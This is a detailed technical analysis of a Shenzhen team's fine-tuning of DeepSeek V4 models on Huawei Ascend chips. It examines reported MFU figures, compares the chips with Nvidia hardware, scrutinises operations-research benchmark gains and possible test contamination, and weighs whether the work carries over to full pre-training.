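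Attention accounts for a small part of the difference. V4-Pro has 128 attention heads, each using vectors of 512 numbers, but its compression limits how many entries each token attends to. By a rough count, attention adds 8.5 per cent to the arithmetic at 8,192 tokens.

Recomputation could account for the rest, because it raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts this repeated work.

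| | Before tuning (78 s) | After tuning (27 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Six operations per active parameter | 8.2% | 23.7% |
| With attention added | 8.9% | 25.7% |
| With recomputation added as well | 11.9% | 34.3% |
| MFU reported in *SLAI T-Rex* | 11.67% | 34.22% |

The estimates in the third row are close to the reported values both before and after tuning, so the team probably included recomputation.

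The recorded activity of the multiplying units supports the same conclusion. In the untuned step, the five main kinds of matrix multiplication took about 12.2 seconds, and the units were active for about 8 of those, or 10.2 per cent of the 78-second step. The matrix work inside attention would add roughly another percentage point. The total is close to the reported 11.67 per cent, but it includes the repeated forward pass, so the useful work alone must have accounted for less.

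A lower assumed peak rate for the die could also explain the higher MFU, as could a formula that counts attention as if every token read all the earlier ones. Only the team can settle the question, by publishing the formula and settings. Until then, about 26 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the strict MFU, and 34 per cent is probably the share of peak arithmetic that the chips performed, counting repeated calculations.

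The 2.93-fold improvement survives this correction, since the same method would have inflated the figures before and after tuning alike.

### Eleven hours or several days

凤凰网 mentions several days of continuous training, but 1,500 steps would take only 11 hours at the final pace. Slower early steps can't explain all of the gap, because even at the untuned 78 seconds per step, 1,500 steps would have taken 32.5 hours.

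The article does not give a breakdown, but it describes the 1,500 steps as cumulative (累计), so they may come from several runs with pauses for tuning in between. It also reports that the team got continued pre-training and fine-tuning working on V4-Flash during the same project, so the several days of monitoring may include those runs.

The June fine-tuning set had 3,000 examples. With 1,024 sequences per step and one example per sequence, the model would go through the whole set in about three steps. Fine-tuning on that set must therefore have taken up a small part of the 1,500 steps, unless the model saw the same examples hundreds of times. The rest was presumably continued pre-training or testing of the system. The speed measurement is valid either way, because the chips do the same work whether the text is new or repeated.

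### The comparison with Nvidia chips

No one has published a full-parameter training run of V4-Pro on Nvidia hardware to compare these numbers with. The closest substitute is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

DeepSeek's engineers report an MFU of 38.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), or 43.7 per cent counting comparisons between a token and later ones, which the model never uses. The lower figure corresponds to about 385 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic per chip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,048 TFLOPS per chip for the same model on Nvidia's newer GB200.

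| Processor | Model | Useful TFLOPS per processor | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C package, reported MFU | V4-Pro | 257 | 34.2% |
| Ascend 910C package, estimate without recomputation | V4-Pro | about 193 | about 26% |
| Nvidia H800 | V3 | 385 | 38.9% |
| Nvidia GB200 | V3 | 1,048 | about 42% |

The Shenzhen result is respectable as a share of peak, even after the correction, and is in the usual range for Ascend: Huawei has reported 30 per cent for its own Pangu Ultra MoE. The 910C is much further behind Nvidia's chips in absolute speed. An H800, a chip from 2023, did 1.5 to 2 times as much useful work per second as a 910C package, and a GB200 did 4 to 5.5 times as much.

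These ratios reflect differences between the models as well as the quality of the chips. V3 has simpler attention and ordinary residual connections, so it has fewer of the small, slow operations that troubled the Shenzhen team. DeepSeek also designed V3 with the H800 in mind, and Yan and colleagues were improving Nvidia's training library. V4-Pro would probably reach a lower MFU than V3 on Nvidia chips too, at least at first.

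### Why equal MFU does not mean equal speed

At the same MFU of 34 per cent, a 910C package would do about 257 TFLOPS of useful work, an H800 about 338 and a GB200 about 850. The same job would take the Ascend system 3.3 times as long as an equal number of GB200s.

Zuo and colleagues use a similar measure for inference. Their system processed more tokens per TFLOPS of peak rate than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. This shows that Huawei's software made good use of the chip, but it doesn't show that the chip is faster than Nvidia's, because the measure divides by each chip's peak rate.

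The number format complicates the comparison further. V3's training used 8-bit numbers (FP8) for most of its large matrix multiplications, which an H800 can do twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but DeepSeek measured MFU against the BF16 peak. Measured against the FP8 peak, the same run's MFU would be only about 19 per cent. The Shenzhen run would then look more efficient than DeepSeek's even by the strict estimate, although the actual speed of both systems would be unchanged.

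The 910C has no native FP8 support, so a team training on it can't use FP8 to speed up the run. An MFU based on BF16 reflects this hardware disadvantage only indirectly, through the higher scores that FP8 systems can reach.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix384 draws about 559 kilowatts and a rack of 72 GB200 chips about 145. That is roughly 1.5 kilowatts per 910C package and 2 per GB200, including each one's share of the networking and other equipment. At the speeds in the table, the Ascend system would need about three to four times as much electricity for the same amount of useful arithmetic. A buyer with cheap power and no access to Nvidia's best chips may accept the higher power use.

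### What a fair test would need

A like-for-like test would start the Nvidia and Ascend systems from the same V4-Pro weights and give them the same data in the same order, with equal sequence lengths and batch sizes. Each system should use its own layout and kernels, since forcing one system's layout on the other would mostly measure how badly it fits. The test should measure tokens per second per package, total energy, and the time to reach a given loss. Time to a given loss matters if one side uses FP8, because rounding errors could make the model learn less per step and offset some of the gain from faster steps.

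A fair comparison of Ascend and Nvidia chips would also need similarly mature software on both. The Shenzhen team made its own system almost three times as fast within weeks, so comparing it with an untuned Nvidia recipe could easily favour Ascend, and a comparison made before the tuning would have been just as unfair to Huawei.

V4-Flash would make a cheaper first test. AMD has trained it on MI355X chips entirely in BF16, the format the 910C also relies on. The Shenzhen team fine-tuned it on 128 dies, or 64 packages, with 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens in each step, so anyone with the step time could calculate the speed per package. AMD was pre-training the model, but the work per token is nearly the same if the sequences are equally long.

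The team could clear up most of the uncertainty about V4-Pro without another run by publishing the sequence length, the number of dies and the formula it used for MFU. Those details would show whether the true efficiency was closer to 26 or 34 per cent, and whether "a thousand chips" meant 512 packages.

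## Whether the training improved the model

After the training, V4-Pro solved 1,224 of the 1,627 operations research problems in four tests, up from 1,119 before it. Nearly all of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Continued pre-training (CPT) added so few correct answers that chance could explain them. The tests favour the trained model in several ways, so the gain in ordinary use is probably smaller.

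### From a word problem to a solver program

One test question concerns a store that pays senior citizens $500 a week and young adults $750. The store needs at least 50 workers, at least 10 of them young adults, and at least one young adult for every three seniors. It wants the lowest possible wage bill, which must stay below $30,000. With x seniors and y young adults, the mathematical model is

minimise 500x + 750y

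subject to x + y ≥ 50, y ≥ 10, 3y ≥ x and 500x + 750y ≤ 30,000

The language model has to translate this problem into a short Python program. Gurobi, the commercial solver the team used, then searches for the best values of x and y.

V4-Flash got all four constraints right but allowed the numbers of seniors and young adults hired to be fractions. The solver returned 37.5 seniors and 12.5 young adults, at $28,125. The best whole-number answer is 37 seniors and 13 young adults, at $28,250. V4-Flash made the same mistake when given five worked examples and when given 16 attempts.

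The question's wording partly explains the error. It ends by asking for "a LP", a linear program, in which variables may take fractional values, so anyone who followed it literally would also have lost the mark.

Many other failures had little to do with mathematics. In a capital-budgeting problem, V4-Flash put formatting marks around a program when the task asked for bare code. This made the first line invalid Python, so the answer scored zero. *SLAI T-Rex* counts 661 failures by the original V4-Flash on its first attempt, of which 199 were errors of this general kind, such as broken syntax, misuse of Gurobi's commands or misread data files.

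### What each test scores

*SLAI T-Rex* does not list the number of problems in each test, but it can be worked out from the scores. For example, 84.08 per cent is 243 correct answers out of 289. Failure totals calculated from the test sizes in the table also match the team's exactly, for one attempt, for 16 attempts and with worked examples.

| Test | Problems | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
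| NL4OPT | 289 | The program returns the reference value |
| OptiBench | 600 | The program returns the reference value |
| B4O-Feasible | 344 | The program runs and returns the reference value |
| B4O-ORGEval | 394 | The mathematical model has the same structure as the reference |

NL4OPT is a set of short word problems from a competition. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) describes it as an easy benchmark with simple constraints. OptiBench is harder, with many tables and some nonlinear problems. The other two tests use Bench4Opt, which keeps each problem's data separate from its description.

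*SLAI T-Rex* gives two different rules for B4O-Feasible. One requires a program to return the reference value, while the other requires only that it run and find a feasible solution. The first rule is probably the one used, because the team counts a water-distribution program as a failure for returning 265.58 instead of 531.15. The team blames the program's treatment of evaporation. But the wrong answer is half the reference value to 13 digits, so it is more likely that either this program or the reference program counts something twice.

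B4O-ORGEval turns each mathematical model into a graph and doesn't use the answer. The graph has a point for every variable and every constraint. A line joins each variable to each constraint that contains it, and is labeled with the variable's coefficient there. The store problem's graph would have two points for variables and four for constraints.

The Weisfeiler-Lehman test then compares the two graphs. It gives each point a label, then repeatedly replaces that label with one that combines it with the labels of the point's neighbours. If the two graphs end up with different sets of labels, the models differ. Matching labels do not always prove that the graphs are the same, but *ORGEval* (2025) sets out conditions under which they do. The method is fast because it does not have to solve the problem.

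This test catches programs that reach the right number by luck, but it also rejects some correct ones. The order and names of the variables don't matter, but a program that wrote x + y = 50 as two inequalities would have one constraint too many and would fail, despite giving the same answer. A high score therefore partly reflects how closely the model's programs match the usual form of the reference solutions.

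### Solver-checked documents for continued pre-training

The team built the CPT data around synthetic documents that a solver had checked. A generator first creates a planning problem as structured data, and the solver, Gurobi, solves it. The system discards duplicates, problems with no solution, and problems where the best plan is to do nothing. A language model then rewrites the problem as a business story without revealing the answer. A model has to recover the mathematics from the story alone and write a program. The system keeps the document only if the program's answer matches Gurobi's and the required variables and constraints are present.

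An appendix to *SLAI T-Rex* illustrates these checks with an operator that chooses which of three sites to open. The figures for the zones are costs per unit of service:

| | Fixed cost | Capacity | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 120 | 100 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Site B | 95 | 65 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Site C | 80 | 60 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Demand | | | 40 | 35 | 25 |

A program that omits the fixed costs returns 315, and one that omits the capacities returns 565. Both run without an error, and the solver reports both results as optimal. Comparing the results with the true optimum reveals the mistakes.

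The appendix wrongly gives that optimum as 590, with sites B and C open. Opening A and C costs 200, serving zone 1 from A costs 160, and serving the other two zones from C costs 225. The total is 585, and the plan stays within both sites' capacities. The team made up this example by hand, so the error doesn't mean that the training documents contain similar ones, but it shows why the team was right to check those documents with a solver.

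The team combined the synthetic documents with research papers, textbook material, Gurobi's examples and several public datasets to make a pool of about 100,000 operations research samples. About three-quarters of the final mixture was operations research, and the rest was mathematics, code and general English. When the team trained on operations research alone, general test scores fell by 10 to 15 points and operations research scores did not improve.

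### Why more examples did not help

For SFT, the team used self-distillation, in which a model helps write its own training examples. V4-Flash wrote new problems with answers based on existing problems, and the accepted ones became the starting point for the next round. The team made sets of 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 examples. It then cleaned the set of 10,000 and tested V4-Flash after training it on each version.

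| V4-Flash, one attempt | NL4OPT | OptiBench | B4O-Feasible | B4O-ORGEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.08 | 63.33 | 60.47 | 34.26 | 60.54 |
| 3,000 examples | 80.62 | 60.66 | 64.51 | 43.65 | 62.36 |
| 10,000 examples | 81.66 | 62.67 | 65.07 | 47.21 | 64.15 |
| 50,000 examples | 82.01 | 58.68 | 64.97 | 45.94 | 62.90 |
| 10,000, cleaned, with checklist | 86.93 | 64.17 | 65.93 | 48.73 | 66.44 |
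| CPT, then the cleaned 10,000 | 89.52 | 67.12 | 71.22 | 59.39 | 71.81 |

Training on the 50,000 uncleaned examples gave slightly worse results than training on the 10,000. All three uncleaned sets also made V4-Flash worse at NL4OPT and OptiBench. The team thinks each round of self-distillation repeated and amplified the model's own mistakes, such as allowing fractional numbers of workers. That is plausible, but the team did not test it by cleaning the larger set.

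Cleaning took three steps. One AI tool, the Cleaner, repaired each example. A second, the Reviewer, judged the repair without seeing the Cleaner's reasoning. Finally, the system ran the code. In one transport problem, the Cleaner accidentally changed a cost from 2 to 3 in the mathematical description but left it as 2 in the program, and then approved the result with 95 per cent confidence. The Reviewer caught the contradiction. Of the 10,000 examples, 9,174 passed the Reviewer and 8,881 remained after all three steps, so the "10,000" in the team's summary is the number before cleaning.

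The cleaned version also added a short checklist to many answers, covering whether each variable had to be a whole number, whether to minimise or maximise, and which constraints applied. The repairs alone raised the average from 64.15 to about 65.0, and adding the checklist raised it to 66.44. Neither helped with nonlinear problems, and on OptiBench, errors in writing nonlinear formulas for Gurobi rose from 49 to 56.

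### The matched test of continued pre-training

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that CPT helped V4-Flash. Both models went through 220 steps of SFT with the same examples, learning rate and batch size. Those steps made about three passes through the cleaned set if each sequence held one example. The only planned difference was that one model had gone through CPT first. That model scored higher on all four tests, by 2.6 to 10.7 points.

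The comparison shows that the CPT stage was useful, but not which part of it helped, because the model with CPT had also trained for longer and on more text. A second control trained on an equal amount of general text would show how much of the gain came from the operations research documents.

With one attempt per problem, every score should correspond to a whole number of correct answers, but the published 89.52 per cent of 289 problems is 258.7, and 67.12 per cent of 600 is 402.7. The team may have averaged several runs without mentioning it. The discrepancies are too small to change the result.

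### Five examples in the prompt

The team also tested V4-Flash with four attempts per problem (Pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right) and with five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the average over the four tests.

| V4-Flash | One attempt | Four attempts | One attempt, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.54 | 70.05 | 76.00 |
| After SFT | 66.44 | 72.23 | 77.80 |
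| After CPT and SFT | 71.81 | 78.92 | 79.21 |
| Total gain | 11.27 | 8.87 | 3.21 |

The original V4-Flash model with five examples scored higher than the fully trained model without them. When both had the examples, the gain from training shrank from 11 points to 3, and on B4O-Feasible the trained model was 3.4 points worse. Most of the 11-point gain therefore reflects things V4-Flash could already do once it saw what the tests required.

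The training may still be useful, because including examples makes every request longer and a company might prefer a model that needs none. But someone can write five examples in an afternoon, without the cluster needed to retrain every weight, so a company would want to see the two approaches compared first. The team has not published that comparison for V4-Pro.

The original V4-Flash averaged 78.3 with 16 attempts, almost the same as the trained model with four. Training mostly made correct answers more frequent, and there is less evidence that it enabled the model to solve new kinds of problems.

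With one attempt and no examples, the trained V4-Flash also had the highest average of the models the team compared. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini came second with 67.83 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash third with 66.82. V4-Flash's lead over GPT-5.4-Mini comes entirely from B4O-ORGEval. On the other three tests, V4-Flash averages 75.95 and GPT-5.4-Mini 75.97.

### The results for V4-Pro

For V4-Pro, *SLAI T-Rex* reports only Pass@4. The scores in its abstract, 77.33 for V4-Pro and 71.81 for V4-Flash, therefore come from different measures, and the gap between them does not show that V4-Pro is better. Converted into numbers of problems, V4-Pro's results are:

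| V4-Pro, four attempts | Original | After SFT | After CPT and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT (289) | 250 | 260 | 266 |
| OptiBench (600) | 420 | 417 | 421 |
| B4O-Feasible (344) | 276 | 296 | 293 |
| B4O-ORGEval (394) | 173 | 242 | 244 |
| All problems (1,627) | 1,119 | 1,215 | 1,224 |
| Average of the four percentages | 70.16 | 76.74 | 77.33 |

After SFT, V4-Pro solved a net 96 more problems, far too many to be due to chance. Of these, 69 came from B4O-ORGEval, the test where answers score better if they write the mathematical model in the expected form. V4-Pro's score barely changed on OptiBench, which has the widest range of problems.

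CPT added a net nine solved problems out of 1,627. If the two trained models were equally good and disagreed on 100 problems, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about ten in either direction. Because the team sampled its answers at random for this test, a second round of attempts could easily remove the gain or double it.

On the same measure, V4-Flash's average rose by 2.2 points with SFT and a further 6.7 with CPT, whereas V4-Pro's rose by 6.6 with SFT and a further 0.6 with CPT. V4-Pro may have learned enough operations research during its original pre-training to need little more, or its CPT may have been too short. *SLAI T-Rex* does not give the number of steps or tokens used for V4-Pro's CPT. The team acknowledges that it did not test CPT separately on V4-Pro and relies instead on the matched test with V4-Flash.

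After training, V4-Flash scored 78.92 and V4-Pro scored 77.33, though V4-Pro is nearly six times the size and should do better. Even before training, the two were level on average, and V4-Pro was behind on every test except B4O-Feasible. V4-Pro may have lost marks for the format of its answers, or the team may have tested the two models differently. A breakdown of V4-Pro's failures, like the one the team published for V4-Flash, would help explain the result.

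凤凰网 reported in June that training on 3,000 examples had raised the ORGEval score by more than five points. The later gains are larger, at 9.4 points for V4-Flash with 3,000 examples and 18 points for V4-Pro with the final data.

### Weaknesses in the tests

The team held out none of the four tests for the final evaluation. It studied 1,456 failures on them before designing the training, and used the tests again to choose among versions of the model after CPT. It also lists "benchmark-facing canonical formulations" among what SFT should teach. This is a sensible way to fix a model's faults, but it means the final scores overstate how well the model would do on new problems.

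B4O-Feasible and B4O-ORGEval also come from *ORGEval*, which several members of the Shenzhen team helped to write. Together they account for 88 of the 105 problems that V4-Pro gained. Nothing suggests that the team misused the answers, and the team states that no reference solution from ORGEval went into the CPT documents. But people who build a test know its conventions well, and V4-Pro learned those conventions in training.

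*SLAI T-Rex* lists OptiBench both as a source of the CPT data and as a test, so the model may have seen test questions during training. The list of sources names OptiBench together with ReSocratic, a related method for generating training problems, so the team may have used only separate training material. But the paper does not say which part of OptiBench the team used, or whether the team removed the test questions. It describes a check of the SFT examples against the test problems, but no such check of the documents collected for CPT. If the CPT data did include test questions, they seem to have helped little, since V4-Pro got only one more OptiBench answer right after training than before.

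Some of the reference answers are wrong too. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports that 11 experts checked the field's common tests by hand and found errors in more than 15 per cent of the problems in every test but one. In IndustryOR, a set of problems from real companies, 54 per cent had errors. Researchers have since corrected several of the tests, and *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses only the corrected versions.

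The Shenzhen team used a version of NL4OPT with 289 problems, and the trained V4-Pro got 266 right. The corrected version in *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) has only 245 problems. If it is the longer set with just the faulty problems removed, at least 21 of the model's 266 answers matched reference answers that other researchers had rejected. Rescoring the saved answers on the corrected set would take very little work.

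A better test would use problems that the team had not used to train or choose the model. The corrected IndustryOR is a candidate, although it has only 100 problems and the team would first have to check them against its training data. Recent planning problems from a company, with answers that its own analysts had checked, would be better still.

### Whether the original models were at their best

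DeepSeek's finished V4 models can answer directly or reason at length first. In *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro scores 56.8 per cent on the programming test LiveCodeBench when it answers directly, 89.8 with its "High" reasoning setting and 93.5 with "Max". The Shenzhen team reports 55.00 for the original V4-Pro, so the team almost certainly tested it with reasoning off.

| V4-Pro | Original | After SFT | After CPT and SFT |
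|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (of 30) | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| AIME 2025 (of 30) | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| LiveCodeBench | 55% | 72% | 67% |
| HumanEval | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CMMLU | 93.88% | 93.75% | 93.12% |

The team included these general tests to check that V4-Pro had not lost other abilities, and on these five it had not. AIME is an American mathematics contest, HumanEval tests simple programming, and CMMLU tests knowledge in Chinese. The rise on the 2025 AIME from 70 to 86.67 per cent amounts to only five more questions, and the gain on the other year's contest to two.

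Training on planning problems would not obviously help a model with contest mathematics and programming. V4-Pro most likely improved at them because many of the training answers begin with a section of reasoning, and it learned to do the same. DeepSeek's own reasoning settings already make the model reason before answering, and at greater length. On LiveCodeBench, the trained model scores more than 20 points below the original model with reasoning set to "High". The team has not published operations research scores for the original model with reasoning switched on, so a user might be able to match the trained model on those problems by changing a setting.

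There is also some doubt about which V4-Flash the team started from. DeepSeek released a "Base" version, which has been through pre-training only, as well as the finished model. The team's scores for its original V4-Flash are very close to those that DeepSeek's model card gives for the Base version:

| | Team's original V4-Flash | DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 69.4 | 69.5 |
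| GSM8K | 89.8 | 90.8 |
| MATH | 58.4 | 57.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the team's original model scores 71.0, while DeepSeek reports 83.0 for the finished V4-Flash without reasoning. Different prompts might explain the gap. But if the team did start from the Base version, some of the improvement on V4-Flash is ordinary instruction-following that DeepSeek's finished model already had. Starting from Base would also help explain why five examples made such a difference, since a model with only pre-training depends heavily on examples to produce answers in the right form.

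V4-Flash's general scores changed little after training. The largest gain was 0.9 points, on the knowledge test MMLU, and the largest loss was 1.8 points, on MMLU-Pro.

### The scores as evidence about the chips

The rise in V4-Pro's scores suggests that the Ascend chips computed gradients without serious errors. The team had rewritten many of the kernels that compute gradients and had cut some intermediate results from 32 bits to 16. A serious error in any of these would probably have stopped the model from learning or damaged its general abilities, and neither happened.

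Small errors are harder to rule out, because training can succeed despite a good deal of noise. The team compared individual kernels with trusted versions, which is the right first check. A stricter check would compare the loss and gradients at each step with those of an identical run on Nvidia chips. The team has not published such a comparison.

The size of the gain depends mainly on the examples and the checklist and has little to do with the chips. The same data would probably have produced much the same model on Nvidia hardware. The scores also don't measure training speed, since a model trained at a third of the pace would have ended up with the same answers.

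The 800-step stability run on V4-Flash in *SLAI T-Rex* went through the 50,000 uncleaned examples about twice, and the team saved a copy of the model every 200 steps. The loss fell smoothly to about 0.079, which means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 92 per cent. The gradients stayed in a normal range.

The model trained on this set scored almost five points lower on OptiBench than the original, so the smooth loss curve was little evidence of quality. The model had become very good at predicting its own earlier answers, including the mistakes.

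The team leaves reinforcement learning for future work. The method would suit operations research well, since a solver can score every program automatically, and *Solver-Informed RL* already trains models this way. V4-Flash's results with 16 attempts suggest that there is a lot to gain, because the model often finds a right answer after getting its first attempt wrong. Reinforcement learning would also test the hardware harder than SFT, because the cluster would have to keep switching between inference and training.

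## Whether the result carries over to pre-training

DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens before the Shenzhen team received it. People disagree most about whether Ascend chips could have done that much larger job too. Most of the team's software would carry over to pre-training, but the post-training run is weak evidence about reliability over months or about keeping a new model stable. Models that Huawei pre-trained itself provide better evidence on both points.

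### Three years at the Shenzhen pace

If each 27-second step covered 8.4 million tokens, the cluster processed about 311,000 tokens per second. At that pace, 33 trillion tokens would take 1,229 days, or about 3.4 years.

Pre-training such a model in three months would take about 14,000 dies, or 7,000 packages in 18 SuperPODs, if speed grows in proportion to the number of dies. This estimate is the same whether the Shenzhen run used 512 or 1,024 dies, because each die would have done the same amount of work in either case.

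The two jobs also differ in kind. The token count and batch size for Shenzhen in this table are estimates:

| | Shenzhen run | DeepSeek's pre-training of V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | DeepSeek's trained weights | Random numbers |
| Steps | More than 1,500 | At least 350,000 |
| Tokens per step | 8.4 million | Up to 94.4 million |
| Total tokens | About 12.6 billion | 33 trillion |
| Text length in tokens | Probably 8,192 | About 4,000, rising to a million |
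| Optimizer | AdamW | Mainly Muon |

### What would transfer

The kernels would transfer most directly, since a pre-training step runs the same operations and a fused kernel saves the same time in it.

Changing the number format would also not lengthen the 3.4-year estimate. DeepSeek built V4's training system on that of V3, which relied heavily on 8-bit numbers. The 910C would have to use 16-bit numbers, which are slower but lose less precision. The estimate already includes this slowdown because it starts from a speed measured on the 910C.

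Communication is harder to judge, but *DeepSeek-V4* has a useful rule for it. A system can hide the time spent on expert routing behind computation if

C / B ≤ V(comp) / V(comm)

where C is the chip's peak computing rate, B is its network bandwidth, and the right-hand side is the number of operations per byte sent. Processing a token in one expert takes 6hd operations, where h is the width of the token (7,168) and d is the inner width of the expert (3,072). DeepSeek sends the token out in 8 bits and gets the result back in 16, which makes 3h bytes and a limit of 2d, or 6,144 operations per byte. With 16 bits in both directions, the limit falls to 1.5d, or 4,608.

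Inside a SuperPOD, a die has a peak rate of 376 trillion operations per second and a measured bandwidth of 167 billion bytes per second. The ratio is about 2,250 operations per byte, well under the limit. Between SuperPODs, the bandwidth is an eighth as large, so the ratio rises to about 18,000, or four times the limit. A pre-training system should therefore keep all expert routing inside single SuperPODs. This is possible because one SuperPOD has 49 terabytes of memory, and V4-Pro's weights, gradients and optimizer data take up 25.6 terabytes.

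Each SuperPOD could then train its own copy of the model and exchange only gradients with the others. Each die would hold gradients for about 2.1 billion parameters and send roughly 8 gigabytes per step, which would take 0.4 seconds at an eighth of the usual bandwidth. With DeepSeek's largest batch and a three-month schedule, a step would last about 22 seconds, so even an exchange several times slower would slow training only slightly. The Shenzhen team probably used parts of at least two SuperPODs, in which case it may have tested such an exchange on a small scale.

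### Failures over three months

The Shenzhen run went about 11 hours without an interruption, but this is little evidence of how a job lasting months would go. If each die failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,024 dies would have a failure about every 43 hours and a 77 per cent chance of completing 11 hours without one. At the same failure rate per die, a cluster of 14,000 dies would have a failure about every three hours, or about 690 in three months.

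Every failure stops the whole job until the system finds the fault, brings in a spare and reloads the last saved copy of the model. If this took 20 minutes each time, the cluster would lose nearly ten of its 90 days. Pre-training therefore depends heavily on recovery software, which an uninterrupted run never has to use.

### A different optimizer and longer texts

The Shenzhen team used AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4 because it found that the model learned faster and more stably with it. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the recent gradients, then uses ten rounds of matrix multiplication to even out the strength of the result in different directions, so that a few directions don't dominate the update.

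Muon should suit the Ascend chip reasonably well, since the extra work it requires is mostly matrix multiplication. By a rough count, it would add less than 1 per cent to the arithmetic with DeepSeek's largest batch and about 9 per cent with the smaller Shenzhen batch. It also keeps one running average per parameter instead of two, which would save about 6.4 terabytes of memory.

The team's swap optimizer would need changes, however, because Muon needs a complete matrix at once, while AdamW can update any chunk of numbers on its own. Each expert's matrices already sit whole on one die, so the system could load them one by one. The attention matrices, which the team splits between two dies, would need an extra exchange.

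Text length could cause more trouble. DeepSeek started with texts of about 4,000 tokens and extended them to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million. It trained V4-Flash with dense attention for the first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro for longer, and introduced sparse attention only when the texts reached 64,000 tokens.

The Shenzhen team's faster kernel for sparse attention becomes wasteful as texts grow. At 65,536 tokens, it would read up to 16 times as many compressed entries as it needs. The team trained V4-Flash on texts of this length, so training on long texts is possible on Ascend, but the measured speed of V4-Pro is probably a poor guide to how fast it would run.

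### Loss spikes

During pre-training, the loss sometimes spikes, and the model may recover slowly or not at all. DeepSeek's engineers had this problem with V4. They could go back to an earlier copy of the model, but the spikes returned. They found that the spikes always accompanied extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make those values more extreme.

One remedy was the cap in the SwiGLU function, which the Shenzhen team's kernels also apply. The other was anticipatory routing, in which the model processes each token with its current weights but chooses the experts with weights from some steps earlier, so that a sudden change in the weights can't immediately change the routing as well. Training is about 20 per cent slower while anticipatory routing is on, so the system uses it only after a spike. The system first goes back to a slightly earlier copy of the model,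 then switches anticipatory routing on, and later switches it off.

DeepSeek also wrote its kernels so that the same input always gives the same result, down to the last bit. This is hard because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Engineers can use this repeatability to rerun the steps before a spike and look for its cause. A team pre-training on Ascend would want its own kernels to be repeatable too.

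The Shenzhen run had no skipped steps, which is encouraging, but the team began with V4-Pro weights that DeepSeek had already stabilised, including those of a trained router. In pre-training, a model starts from random weights and changes much more, and its router has to learn how to spread tokens among 384 experts.

### What DeepSeek trained V4 on

In its account of pre-training, *DeepSeek-V4* gives the batch sizes, learning rates and text lengths but does not name the chips. Its description of the software strongly suggests that they were Nvidia's. To make the backward pass of attention repeatable, DeepSeek gave each "SM" its own memory for adding up gradients. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for a processing unit on its chips. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication and set up its kernel compiler so that the results could match those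 of handwritten CUDA code bit for bit.

Ascend appears in the inference tests of the expert-routing scheme, but the kernel that DeepSeek published for this scheme was the CUDA version.

These details do not show which Nvidia chips the company had or how it got them. US officials allege that they were smuggled Blackwell processors, but the technical report is not enough to confirm this. The details also do not rule out that Ascend chips did some of the work. They are compatible with Huawei's statement that its chips handled part of V4-Flash's training, but "part" could mean anything from a short stage of fine-tuning to most of the pre-training. V4-Flash also needed only about a quarter as much pre-training arithmetic as V4-Pro.

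The belief that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Huawei chips seems to come from this statement, the launch-day support for running V4 on Ascend, and the June announcement, which mentioned training a model "from zero". None of these is evidence about the pre-training of V4-Pro. A November report in the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), also counts against the belief. The newspaper wrote that Ascend chips had so far mainly supported inference for DeepSeek's models.

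### What Huawei has pre-trained on Ascend

Huawei had published accounts of pre-training on Ascend a year before the Shenzhen run. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by the company's own model team, describes a model of 135 billion parameters that learned from 13.2 trillion tokens on 8,192 Ascend NPUs. The model is dense, which means that every parameter works on every token. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter gives

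6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations

for Pangu Ultra, and 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 0.97 × 10²⁵ for V4-Pro. If Huawei's account is accurate, Ascend chips had therefore already done slightly more pre-training arithmetic for one model than V4-Pro requires.

The job must also have taken months, since it would have lasted about 80 days even if each NPU had sustained half the peak rate of a 910C die. This is much stronger evidence than the Shenzhen run that the chips can sustain long training, although it comes from the company that sells them.

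A dense model avoids the hardest part of the problem because it has no experts or routing. Huawei also changed the design to keep training stable, adding normalization steps around each part of a layer, scaled to the depth of the network. It reports that this eliminated the loss spikes. DeepSeek's design has its own sources of instability, so the same change might not be enough.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model closer to V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters that Huawei trained on about 6,000 NPUs at an MFU of 30.0 per cent. The system processed 1.46 million tokens per second, up from 0.61 million before tuning, when it ran on about 4,000 NPUs at an MFU of 18.9 per cent. At the higher speed, 33 trillion tokens would take about 262 days, and V4-Pro is larger and needs more arithmetic for each token.

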